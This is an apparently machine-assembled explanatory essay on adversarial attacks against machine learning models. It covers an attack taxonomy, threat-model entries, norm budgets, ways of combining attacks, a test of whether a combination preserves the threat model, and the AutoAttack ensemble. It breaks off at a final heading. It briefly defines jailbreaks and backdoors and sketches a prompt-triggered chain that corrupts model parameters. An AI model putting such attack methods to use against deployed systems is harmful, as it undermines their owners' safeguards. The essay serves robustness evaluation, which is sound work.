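# Combining adversarial attacks: when the original threat model still holds, and how to compare attacks fairly

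## What an attack assumes about the attacker

An adversarial attack on a machine learning system is a deliberate attempt to make the system give wrong answers or reveal information its owner meant to keep private. The target is usually a model, which is a function with many numerical parameters. A developer sets these parameters by training the model on example data, then uses the model on new inputs. Researchers were attacking spam filters by 2004, and the literature now also covers attacks on image classifiers, malware detectors, speech recognizers and chatbots.

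Every adversarial attack assumes something about what the attacker has and can do. One may assume a full copy of the model, while another assumes only that the attacker can send images to a paid service and read back a label. Researchers often combine several attacks to get a stronger one, and the combined attack may require something that none of the original attackers had. We need to check the original assumptions to know whether it does and how to interpret its success rate.

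### The main kinds of attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates attacks on the training stage from attacks on a model already in use.

Evasion happens at the later stage. The attacker changes an input so that the model gets it wrong, and the changed input is called an adversarial example. Changes to an image can be too small for a person to notice, but some are visible. Vassilev and colleagues describe printed eyeglass frames that led face recognition systems to miss the wearer or take them for someone else. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. The nearest equivalent of evasion for language models is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce output its developer has tried to block.

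In poisoning, the attacker adds or alters training records, either to lower the model's overall accuracy or to change its output on a few chosen inputs. A backdoor is a special case in which the poisoned records carry a pattern called the trigger, such as a small patch on an image. The model learns to connect the trigger with an output the attacker chose, but behaves normally on inputs without it. Backdoors usually require control over both the training data and the later inputs, unlike every other attack in the taxonomy.

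Inference attacks try to learn about the training data. Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in it. Models tend to make smaller errors on records they were trained on, so the simplest version compares the model's loss (a numerical measure of error) on the record with a fixed threshold. Membership alone can be sensitive, for example when the training data come from a study of patients with a rare disease. Attribute inference fills in a sensitive field of a record, such as a person's race. Property inference, also called distribution inference, infers a property of the whole dataset. *SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026), whose title is short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey, gives the example of distinguishing a model trained on data with a male-to-female ratio of 0.1 from one trained at 0.9. Data reconstruction recovers the records themselves or,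 as *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) describes it, the average record of a class.

In model extraction, the attacker sends inputs to a model and trains a copy on its outputs. The copy will not have the same parameters, but it can give similar outputs. The attacker can inspect the copy freely, so extraction is often a step toward another attack. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, point out that most studies nonetheless treat each kind of attack in isolation.

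### Five entries

A threat model is the stated set of assumptions about an attacker. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) sort these assumptions into goals, knowledge and capabilities. Duddu and colleagues use much the same categories to describe colluding attackers. Carlini and colleagues regard the threat model as part of any defense. Without one, a claim that a model is robust is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

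Three categories are too coarse for judging combined attacks. "Knowledge" covers both what the attacker knows about the model and what data they hold, while "capabilities" covers both what they may change and what resources they may use. A combined attack can assume more than the original attacks in just one of these respects, so it helps to split both categories, which gives five entries. The table lists them for an attack on a classifier of everyday photographs from *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018).

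| Entry | What it fixes | In the attack by Ilyas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Which outcome counts as success | The classifier outputs one randomly chosen target class |
| Access to the model | What the attacker knows of it or gets back from it | Probabilities for all classes, no parameters |
| Data | What the attacker holds beforehand | The image to alter |
| Permitted change | How far inputs or training data may depart from the originals | At most 0.05 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1; training data untouched |
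| Cost | Queries, computing and time | Up to a million queries per image |

The second and third entries describe what the attacker knows, and the fourth describes what the attacker can alter. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) also makes this distinction. An attacker may have read the whole training set without being able to change a single record. For poisoning, the fourth entry should give the number of records the attacker controls and say whether the attacker also controls their labels, which is not the case in clean-label poisoning.

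Computational effort is the assumption about an attacker that is easiest to leave out. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) makes it a separate part of an attacker's capability. Membership inference shows why. Applying the loss threshold takes almost no computing. A rival method trains thousands of shadow models, which are models the attacker builds on data of known membership to learn how outputs depend on training data. It therefore needs a great deal of computing and many samples from the right distribution. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the two methods have similar precision at low false positive rates. They differ almost entirely in the data and computing they need.

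### Measuring the permitted change

For images, the permitted change is usually a bound on a norm, a rule that turns all the pixel changes into a single number. Let x be an input with true label y, and let f be the classifier. An input x′ is an adversarial example within the perturbation budget ε if

‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y.

For a targeted attack, the second condition becomes f(x′) = t, where t is the class the attacker wants. The subscript p specifies the norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is the straight-line distance.

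Take a gray image of four pixels with brightness 0.20, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90, where 0 is black and 1 is white.

| Altered image | ℓ∞ size of change | ℓ2 size of change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24, 0.54, 0.74, 0.94 (every pixel up by 0.04) | 0.04 | √(4 × 0.04²) = 0.08 |
| 0.26, 0.50, 0.70, 0.90 (one pixel up by 0.06) | 0.06 | √(0.06²) = 0.06 |

An ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 allows the first change but not the second, while an ℓ2 budget of 0.07 allows only the second. An attack that stays within one budget may therefore exceed the other, and the two norms can differ more on larger images. If an image has n values, changing each by ε produces a change of size ε in the ℓ∞ norm and ε√n in the ℓ2 norm. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs, has 3,072 values per image. Its usual ℓ∞ budget is 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, or about 0.031 on the 0-to-1 scale, which allows ℓ2 changes as large as 1.74. For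 MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the usual ℓ∞ budget is 0.3, roughly ten times as large.

The norm and ε are part of the claim being tested. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defense whose designers claim robustness to ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5. An attacker who defeats it with ℓ∞ changes below 0.1 has learned something useful about the defense but has not broken it, because its designers never claimed robustness to ℓ∞ changes.

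Norm bounds suit images better than most other kinds of input. A malware author does not care how many bytes change as long as the program still works, and most research on language models sets no bound on the prompt. However, as Schwinn and colleagues observe, an attacker with no constraints can typically get past any defense, so in image classification an unconstrained attack is useful for little more than checking that the evaluation works.

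### Grades of access

An attacker with white-box access knows the model's parameters. They can therefore compute the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel most increases the model's error, and change the image accordingly. Vassilev and colleagues also count knowledge of the training data as part of white-box access, whereas Carlini and colleagues mention only the model and its parameters. Listing knowledge of the data separately removes this ambiguity.

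With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs (queries) and observe the output, which may be a score for every class, scores for the top few classes (top-k scores), or just a label. Finer schemes exist, including one with four axes, but these three levels of access already make a large difference. Ilyas and colleagues built an attack for each level and ran all three against the same classifier, with the same goal and perturbation budget (0.05).

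| What each query returns | Success rate | Median queries | Images tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 | 1,000 |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | 1,000 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | 100 |

An attacker who sees all the scores can estimate the gradient by making small random changes to the image and measuring how the target class's score changes. An attacker who sees only labels can build a substitute for that score by adding random noise to the image many times and counting how often the model still returns the target label. This repetition raises the query count more than two-hundredfold. One commercial image service charged about $2.40 per thousand queries at the time, so a median attack would cost under $30 with full scores and about $6,500 with labels.

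The two more restricted attacks also assume that the attacker has an image from the target class, because both start from such an image and work back toward the original. With less access, the attacks needed more queries and slightly more data.

### Why attackers cannot always be ranked

In some pairs of attackers, one is clearly stronger than the other. The survey *SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024) formalizes this comparison for what an attacker knows. One source of information dominates another if the attacker can work out the second from the first. Scores dominate labels because the label is the class with the highest score. Parameters dominate scores because anyone who has the parameters can run the model and obtain its scores. Knowing the model's architecture and being able to query it for labels can't be ranked this way, since neither can be worked out from the other.

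Whole threat models can be compared in the same way. For a fixed goal, one threat model is at least as permissive as another if it grants the attacker at least as much on every remaining entry. Any attack that runs under the stricter one then also runs under the looser one. If each grants more than the other on some entry, neither is more permissive. Suppose one attacker holds 50,000 records resembling the training data and may send 1,000 queries, while a second holds 500 records and may send 100,000 queries. Neither attacker is stronger, because the first might train a good stand-in for the model and barely need the queries, while the second might succeed by trial and error. Mathematicians call an ordering that leaves some pairs unranked a partial order. The four-pixel image showed this within a single entry, where neither of two budgets contained the other.

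Published results suggest that the entries substitute for one another. In the survey by Fenaux and Kerschbaum, an attack that used the target's training data and training method, but never queried the target, succeeded 93.48% of the time on average against undefended classifiers. An attack that used only labels from the target, and no data, reached 99.49%. The two attacks used different norms, so comparing these figures does not establish which attacker had the advantage. They do show that an attacker with less access to the target can use data to make up for much of what is missing.

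### Attack success rate and robust accuracy

Attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attack's goal. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Ideally, it would count only inputs for which no permitted change causes an error. Checking every permitted change is usually infeasible, so researchers report accuracy under the attacks they ran. The published figure is therefore an upper bound, and a stronger attack can only lower it. This is a major reason for combining attacks.

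Both measures depend on which inputs are counted. Suppose a model classifies 90% of clean inputs correctly and an attack then makes it misclassify 40% of those. Robust accuracy is 0.90 × 0.60, or 54%. The success rate is 40% if only the initially correct inputs count as attempts, and 46% if every input does, because the model's own mistakes then count as successes. Fenaux and Kerschbaum object to counting every input, arguing that it rewards attacks on poor models. They propose subtracting the square of the error rate on clean inputs from the square of the success rate.

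Repeated tries matter even more. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calculates their effect for language models, whose answers vary from one run to the next. A prompt that succeeds 1% of the time has a 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%, chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries, so the success rate reported for the same prompt on the same model could be 1% or 98%, depending on whether it is measured per try or over all 392.

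Success rate and robust accuracy can be interpreted only if the threat model is stated. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other embodied systems, also makes this point about success rates. For example, the full-score attack by Ilyas and colleagues had a success rate of 99.2% with a cap of a million queries. Since the median attack took 11,550 queries, a cap of 10,000 would have pushed the rate below 50%, and an attacker who saw only labels could not have run this attack. Robust accuracy also depends on the threat model. The classifier in that experiment was right on 78% of clean images, so its robust accuracy at ε = 0 is 78%. At ε = 1, the attacker may replace the picture with any other picture, and robust accuracy can fall to zero.

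## Ways to combine attacks and how to tell whether the assumptions survive

A combined attack may do better than its components because it is better at finding errors within the original limits, or because it uses more than those limits allow. The success rate alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

### Four ways of combining attacks

In the table, x is the original input, A₁ and A₂ are existing attacks, and A is the combined attack.

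| Way of combining | What the attacker does | One-line description |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of | Runs several attacks separately on the same input and keeps the best result | A(x) = whichever of A₁(x), …, Aₖ(x) gives the model the highest loss |
| Sequential | Applies one attack to the output of another | A(x) = A₂(A₁(x)) |
| Merged | Builds one algorithm from parts of several | A = (s₁, l₂, u₁), where A₁ = (s₁, l₁, u₁) and A₂ = (s₂, l₂, u₂) |
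| Supply | Gives one attack something that another attack produced | A(x) = A₂(x, z), where z is the output of A₁ |

In the row for merged attacks, s is the starting point of the search, l is the loss function that scores each candidate input, and u is the rule for choosing the next candidate. Attacks can also be divided into parts in other ways.

Suppose an attacker has one attack that adds noise to a photo and another that rotates it. In a best-of combination, the attacker tries each on the original photo and keeps whichever fools the classifier. In a sequential combination, the attacker rotates the photo and then adds noise to the rotated version. In merging, the attacker replaces the noise attack's loss function with one from a third attack. An extraction attack can also supply the noise attack with a model. The attacker first extracts a copy of the classifier and then uses the copy to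 work out the noise.

The easiest way to tell these combinations apart is to look at what one attack passes to the next. In a best-of combination, the attacks pass nothing to each other, because each starts from x. In a sequence, each attack passes its altered input to the next. In supply, one attack gives another something else, such as a set of records, a fact about the training data or a copy of the model. A merged attack leaves at least one of the original attacks incomplete. Many published attacks combine in more than one of these ways. For example, an attacker may prepare an altered image on an extracted copy of the model and then refine that image by querying the real model, which is supply followed by a sequence.

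In a supply combination, the outcome of one attack meets a prerequisite of another. Duddu and colleagues use this condition to predict which attackers would gain by colluding, but it also applies to a single attacker. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) classifies such combinations by whether one attack helps the main attack at its preparation, execution or evaluation stage.

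### The preservation test

To test whether a combined attack preserves the original threat model, we first have to decide which threat model is the original. If a paper claims to break a defense, the original is the threat model that the defense's designers stated. If the paper claims to improve on an earlier attack, the original is that attack's threat model. Components often have different threat models, and a combined attack can stay within one while exceeding another.

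The evaluator then writes down the five entries for each component and works out what the combination needs in each.

| Entry | What the combination needs |
|---|---|
| Goal | Every outcome that the combined attack counts as a success |
| Access to the model | Every kind of access that any component uses |
| Data | Everything that any component needs beforehand, except what an earlier component produces |
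| Permitted change | The distance from the original input to the final one, plus all changes to training data |
| Cost | The total for all components, including attempts that fail |

The rule for access follows Fenaux and Kerschbaum's framework. If neither of two sources of information can be derived from the other, the combined attacker has both. A source that answers queries also has a count of the queries left, and two attacks that use the same source share that count.

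Let N be the list of what the combination needs and T the original threat model. The combined attack preserves the threat model if

Nᵢ ≤ Tᵢ for each of the five entries i,

where ≤ means "requires no more than the other allows". If the two cannot be ranked, as with some pairs of norm bounds, the condition fails. If the combination exceeds T anywhere and the paper states this, it is a declared extension. If the paper presents the result as though T still held, it is a silent violation. The same attack can be either, depending on how its designers report it, and a silent violation need not be deliberate.

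The data rule leaves out what an earlier component produces because a threat model describes what the attacker has at the outset, not what they learn during the attack. This matters most for model extraction, which Liu and colleagues exclude from their study on the grounds that it turns a black-box model into a white-box one. Under the preservation test, an attacker who extracts a copy of the model through queries still started with black-box access. The combination therefore preserves the access entry, provided that the evaluator counts the extraction queries under cost and the inputs used for them under data.

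By the same reasoning, a combined attack can require less access than one of its components would alone. Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: A Systems Perspective on Compound AI Threats and Countermeasures*, rank attackers from those with only remote access to those who can physically handle the hardware. They describe a chain in which a remote user's prompt exploits a bug in a software library, causing repeated reads of memory next to the model's parameters. These reads flip bits in the parameters and change the model's predictions. Tampering with memory ordinarily requires the ability to run code on the machine, but here the attacker starts with a prompt. The chain is an illustration, not an experiment. It would also fail the test against any threat model that permits changes only to inputs, because it alters the model itself.

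The test needs all five entries, and published threat models often leave some out. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defenses from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and found that 27% did not mention cost. Standard labels don't reliably supply the missing entries, because papers define them differently. One paper in the review defined a black-box attacker as having no knowledge of the target and no surrogate datasets, while another gave its black-box attacker ready-made local models for the same task. An attack designed under the looser definition could violate the stricter one without the label showing it.

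### A worked example

Suppose the developers of a photo classifier claim that it resists attackers who stay within the limits in the second column of the table below. A noise attack uses the classifier's scores to change each pixel value separately by up to 0.03. A tint attack shifts the colors of the whole photo by up to 0.02. It needs the classifier's labels but not its scores, and it uses a collection of similar photos to choose natural-looking tints. An evaluator runs the noise attack and then applies the tint attack to its output.

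| Entry | Original threat model | Noise attack | Tint attack | Both in sequence | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Any wrong label | Any wrong label | Any wrong label | Any wrong label | Yes |
| Access to the model | Scores for all classes | Scores for all classes | Labels | Scores for all classes | Yes |
| Data | The photo and 1,000 similar ones | The photo | The photo and 1,000 similar ones | The photo and 1,000 similar ones | Yes |
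| Permitted change | At most 0.03 per pixel value | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 | No |
| Cost | 10,000 queries per photo | 8,000 | 3,000 | 11,000 | No |

Each attack on its own stays within every limit, but together they exceed the limits on pixel change and queries. The noise attack can raise a pixel value from 0.50 to 0.53, and the tint attack can then raise it to 0.55. Combined, the attacks also use 1,000 more queries than the original threat model allows.

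Suppose the noise attack alone succeeds on 45% of photos and the sequence succeeds on 62%. An evaluator who reports 62% as a result against the developers' claim commits a silent violation. Stating that the attack used changes of up to 0.05 and 11,000 queries would make the result a declared extension instead.

The evaluator could also bring the attack within the original limits by cutting the noise attack to 7,000 queries and, after the tint shift, moving every pixel value back to within 0.03 of its original value. This changes the attack, so the evaluator has to run it again. If it succeeds on 48% of photos, the combination gained three percentage points within the original limits, and the other 14 depended on exceeding them. Alternatively, the evaluator could run the noise attack alone with the larger limits of 0.05 and 11,000 queries. If it also reached 62%, adding the tint attack would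 have been no better than raising the noise attack's limits.

### Which limits each kind of combination tends to exceed

A combined attack can exceed a threat model's limits even when each component attack stays within them, because most of those limits apply to the combined attack as a whole. They cover the total distance from the original input, the total number of queries, and everything the attacker has access to at once. Different ways of combining attacks risk exceeding different limits.

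Best-of combinations mainly increase the number of queries. Every attack starts from the original input, so if each result is within the perturbation budget, the one the attacker keeps is too. But five attacks of 10,000 queries each can use 50,000 queries in total. The attacker may also need more access to the model, because if four of the attacks need only labels and one needs gradients, the combination needs gradients.

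A best-of attacker must also find out which result worked. This is easy with white-box access, because the attacker can try every candidate on their own copy, but harder against a live service. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out that a social network might ban a user the first time they try to upload a prohibited image. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam defenses, whose first layer detects automated activity and blocks repeated queries over short periods. An attacker who gets only one attempt cannot keep the best of five, so a best-of success rate overstates what that attacker could do.

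Sequences put the permitted change at risk. The second attack measures its change from the input it receives, which the first attack has already moved. If their budgets are ε₁ and ε₂ in the same norm, then

‖A₂(A₁(x)) − x‖ ≤ ε₁ + ε₂,

and the total can reach this bound, as the 0.50 pixel did. When the changes are of different kinds, there may be no sensible total. Gilmer and colleagues note that shifting an image by one pixel is barely visible but usually counts as a large change in any of the standard norms. If a threat model allows only small pixel changes, adding a slight shift or rotation is therefore an extension, even if a person would hardly notice it.

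A single part can add an access requirement to a merged attack. If an evaluator pairs an update rule that needs only labels with a loss function computed from scores, the merged attack needs scores. Merging can also remove a safeguard, for instance when the evaluator discards the part containing the step that kept changes within the budget. Merging two white-box attacks with the same budget is usually harmless. The remaining concern is the compute used to choose the parts, since an evaluator who tries hundreds of mixtures and reports only the best has used far more compute than one run suggests.

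Supply tends to exceed the data and cost entries because it is easy to leave out the data and queries used by the first attack. Suppose extracting a copy of a model takes 50,000 queries and each later attack on a photo takes 10. The average is 60 queries per photo over 1,000 photos, but 510 over 100 photos. Whether the attack meets a limit of 100 queries per photo therefore depends on how many photos the attacker wants to alter. A threat model with a per-photo limit should say how to divide shared queries among the photos.

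The first attack's output may also be wrong. If an evaluator gives the second attack the true value instead of the first attack's estimate, they assume the attacker has data it would not have.

### Do real attackers keep to academic limits?

So far, we have used the original threat model as the standard. One might object that real attackers do not keep to the limits in academic threat models, and that an evaluation should represent the attackers a system will face. If both points are right, an evaluator who combines attacks need not keep to those limits either.

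Gilmer and colleagues make the strongest case for the first premise. They examined the scenarios that researchers had used to justify studying small perturbations, and found no compelling case of a real system whose attackers would need a change that nobody could notice. In one common scenario, an attacker subtly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. That attacker could instead cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Pirates who stream a boxing match past a copyright filter can visibly crop the picture, because their viewers don't mind. Malware authors can rewrite any part of a program as long as it still does its job.

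Gilmer and colleagues also tested the leading defense at the time for MNIST digits. The defense aimed to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel value, and other researchers had failed to break it within that limit. Gilmer and colleagues changed only background pixels, but by any amount, which left the digits readable and reduced the model's accuracy to zero. In another attack, they drew a line across the image at a random angle. This attack took a median of six queries to cause an error and required no knowledge of the model.

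An attacker may succeed without altering anything, by submitting ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Many defenses against small perturbations make it easier because they increase errors on ordinary inputs. If a defense raises the error rate from 5% to 10%, the attacker needs about 10 inputs on average instead of 20.

To learn what attackers do in practice, Apruzzese and colleagues obtained records from a commercial phishing detector that had flagged 9,174 web pages as uncertain in July 2022. They inspected 4,600 pages to find 100 that might be adversarial examples, then studied how each one confused the detector. The phishers had changed the style of the company's name in 25 cases, blurred its logo in 23 and cropped images in 20. These are old tricks for defeating software that reads text from images, and there was no sign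 that the phishers had computed gradients.

This is good evidence that simple methods work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones. The sample contained only pages the detector was uncertain about, so it excluded any attack good enough to make the detector confidently wrong. Apruzzese and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot tell for certain how an attacker produced a given page. In slides for a 2023 talk, they wrote "We cannot prove it (yet)" in answer to whether real attackers compute gradients.

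Recent papers on network security and malware take up this argument. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient-based attacks are impractical against network intrusion detection systems, which monitor traffic for signs of an attack, because outsiders can neither see the model's gradients nor query it, and because the features of network traffic constrain one another. However, it relies on earlier work by Apruzzese and others for the claim that no attacker is known to have used gradients to evade such a system. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) responds to the objection by modeling an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best. This attacker doesn't need gradients but still needs some way to tell which change is best.

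The first premise is therefore well supported for the permitted change. For the other entries, real attackers often have less than academic threat models allow. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* reports a survey of 271 people who work with AI in industry. Each of the six attacks it covered was possible in some of their systems, but researchers tended to assume that attackers could alter more of the training data and send more queries than these systems would permit. The survey concerned outsiders' access, so it may understate what an insider could do.

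This weakens the objection as a defense of combined attacks. Apart from sequences, most of the combinations described above exceed the original limits on access, data or cost. Real attackers ignore norm bounds, but that is no reason to assume they can make more queries.

### Three uses of an attack result

The second premise, that an evaluation should represent the attackers a system will face, holds for only some evaluations. Researchers use attack results to refute claims about defenses, rank attack methods and estimate real-world risk, and each use calls for a different threat model.

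An attack must stay within a claim's limits to refute it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives an example of a complete claim: 90% accuracy under ℓ∞ changes of at most 0.031, against an attacker with full white-box access. An attack refutes this claim if it meets those conditions and pushes accuracy below 90%, but not if it needs changes of 0.05, however realistic those changes may be.

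The component attacks' own threat models don't matter here. This claim covers white-box attackers, so an evaluator may add gradients to an attack that originally used only labels, and the result still counts against the claim. Heavy computation is often acceptable too. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming an "infinitely thorough" adversary who will spend whatever time it takes, so a best-of combination of many attacks can preserve the threat model even if no real attacker would run it.

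A claim of this kind can be worth testing even if no attacker exists. Carlini and colleagues note that some researchers study robustness to learn how a system behaves in the worst case. If a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. A deliberate search for errors is more likely to find it, whether or not a real attacker would search that way.

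An evaluator ranking attack methods needs to test them all under the same threat model, but it need not be the original one. A combined attack can be compared with its components under looser limits if the components get those limits too. *Physical AI* also warns against comparing success rates across goals, since making a robot follow a chosen path is different from making it fail at a task. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench, a standard protocol and public leaderboard for ranking implementations of evasion attacks.

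Even under shared rules, the ranking depends on how the evaluator measures the attacker's effort. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a 2021 contest to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors. Four teams fooled every detector with every page, and the organizers ranked them by the number of queries they used.

| Rank | Queries | Time and effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | Two people, finishing on day 42 |
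| 2 | 343 | Not reported |
| 3 | 608 | One person, finishing on day 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | Probably automated, with little human effort |

The third-placed entrant was faster than the winners. The winning team's 42 days overstate its work because it deliberately waited to see how others did, but query counts are also a poor measure of expertise and effort. Attackers with no limit on queries might well prefer the method that came last.

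A threat model used to estimate real-world risk should describe the attackers a system is likely to face. Gilmer and colleagues suggest replacing norm bounds with descriptions of what the attacker must achieve. A changed input might have to preserve particular content, carry a working payload, or just avoid looking suspicious to a person. Some attackers, such as a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone by fooling its face recognition, can use any input.

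A risk estimate also depends on how often attacks happen, which a success rate does not measure. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison between an undefended image classifier and a defended one that made more errors on ordinary images. The defended model was the better choice only if attackers using the assumed method were present at least 7.1% of the time.

### Why some limits are still necessary

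Even if an evaluation should represent real attackers, it still has to limit combined attacks, because real attackers have limits that an estimate of risk must include. Critics of academic threat models propose changing them, not abandoning them. Gilmer and colleagues ask researchers to base their assumptions on real systems. Apruzzese and colleagues want threat models that cover every component of a system and include the costs to both attacker and defender. Both proposals would make silent violations easier to detect, because researchers would write down more of their assumptions about the attacker.

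Carlini and colleagues give a more basic reason for limits, which is that scientific claims must be falsifiable, meaning some experiment could show them to be wrong. If a defense has no stated threat model, its designers can dismiss any successful attack as one they never meant to cover. Some claims may need more than five entries. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which concerns models that predict the consequences of actions, describes attackers along six dimensions, including how long a compromise persists. Adding an entry for persistence would be useful for systems that keep learning or acting after the attack.

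However, a falsifiable claim is not necessarily important. Gilmer and colleagues note that researchers first studied small norm-bounded changes as a toy problem because it was easy to evaluate, and hoped that solutions would carry over to other settings. The best solutions did not seem to carry over. Evaluation also proved harder than expected, and later work showed that 18 proposed defenses were less robust than their designers had reported.

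Carlini and colleagues accept that norm bounds match real threats poorly. They defend the bounds by arguing that a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too, although a model that resists small changes may still be vulnerable. This is plausible when realistic attackers can also make the small changes, since they then have every option the academic attacker had. It is less convincing for a combined attack that stays within the norm bound but needs the model's parameters, because a real attacker without the parameters might be unable to run it.

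Schwinn and colleagues distinguish two purposes of a limit on changes: reflecting what attackers can do in practice and making an evaluation meaningful. This distinction helps explain the disagreement. Gilmer and colleagues show that norm bounds poorly reflect what attackers can do in practice, while Carlini and colleagues defend them mainly as a way to make evaluations meaningful.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that norm bounds gave researchers a way to compare methods, even though resisting small changes was never enough for security. Some work on language models leaves the prompt unbounded and also lets the attacker retrain the model, which can make it unclear what counts as an attack. For example, a user could ask a model to repeat a harmful sentence, and the harmful output would reveal no meaningful new weakness. With limits this loose, almost any combination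 of jailbreaks would pass the preservation test. For the test to be useful, the evaluator would first have to add limits that the original papers left out, such as the number of attempts or whether the attacker may alter the model.

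## Running several attacks and keeping the strongest result

Researchers who test image classifiers usually rely on a best-of combination. The evaluator runs several attacks on each input, and the input counts as robust only if every attack fails. For n test inputs and attacks A₁, …, Aₖ that all respect the same perturbation budget,

robust accuracy = (inputs the model still classifies correctly after each of A₁, …, Aₖ) / n.

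This is also called a worst-case ensemble, because each input is scored against whichever attack is worst for the model. Adding an attack can only lower measured robust accuracy or leave it unchanged, because an input counts as robust only if every attack fails on it.

Suppose one attack fools a model on images 1 to 4 out of ten, and another fools it on images 3 to 6. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%, and together they give 40%. If the second attack had instead fooled the model on the same four images as the first, running it would not have lowered robust accuracy further. An ensemble therefore needs attacks that fail on different inputs.

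### AutoAttack

AutoAttack is the best-known ensemble. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* because many designers were testing their defenses with weak or badly tuned attacks. Its four component attacks have fixed settings so that the evaluator has nothing to tune.

| Component | What it looks for | What it needs | Effort per image |
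|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy loss | Any wrong label | Gradients | 1 run of 100 steps |
| APGD with DLR loss | Each of nine likely wrong classes in turn | Gradients | 9 runs of 100 steps |
| FAB | The smallest change that causes an error, for each of nine classes | Gradients | 9 runs of 100 steps |
| Square Attack | Any wrong label, by random search | Scores for all classes | 5,000 queries |

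The first two are versions of projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD repeatedly changes the image in the direction that increases the model's loss, and after each step moves it back to the nearest point within the budget. The result depends heavily on the step size, which the user has to choose. Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or the highest loss so far has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the image that produced that loss.

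The two versions of APGD use different loss functions because the usual one, cross-entropy, can fail. Cross-entropy is computed from the probability the model gives the correct class. When that probability is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, the gradient becomes zero and the attack has no direction to follow. A model can reach this state just by multiplying all its class scores by a large constant, which changes none of its labels. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss avoids the problem. In its basic form, it is

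DLR = −(z_y − z_other) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z_y is the score of the correct class, z_other is the highest score among the other classes, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. If the correct class scores 10 and the next two score 6 and 2, the loss is −4/8, or −0.5. With scores of 1,000, 600 and 200 it is still −0.5, although the probability of the correct class has gone from 98% to 1 within rounding error. AutoAttack uses a variant of this loss that aims at a chosen wrong class.

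Square Attack uses no gradients, so it is useful against gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist near an input but the model's gradients do not lead to them.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models. It found a lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. For the other model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher, but the designers had used an attack that needed much more computation. The table shows robust accuracy for four of the models.

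| Model | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Designers' figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (CIFAR-10) | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 31.4% |
| B (CIFAR-10) | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |
| C (CIFAR-10) | 69.6% | 29.7% | 29.1% | 66.8% | 26.9% | 66.9% |
| D (MNIST) | 90.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% | 89.6% |

An evaluator who ran only the cross-entropy attack would have reported 89.5% robustness for model A, which actually had none. On model B, FAB failed on every image, and random search did better than every gradient-based attack.

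The ensemble is rarely much stronger than its best component. Across the 46 models in the paper's main results, the largest gap is 2.2 points, for model C, and the gap is under half a point for 39 of them. Most of the benefit comes from not having to know in advance which attack will work. The DLR attack was the most reliable, never more than 12 points behind the best component, while the other three were behind by as much as 59, 70 and 89 points.

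Keeping the best result is riskier when a model's answers vary from run to run, because it also counts attacks that succeeded by chance. For such models, Croce and Hein repeated the evaluation five times and used the attack that did best on average for each image. The same problem arises with repeated attempts on language models.

### How researchers regard AutoAttack now

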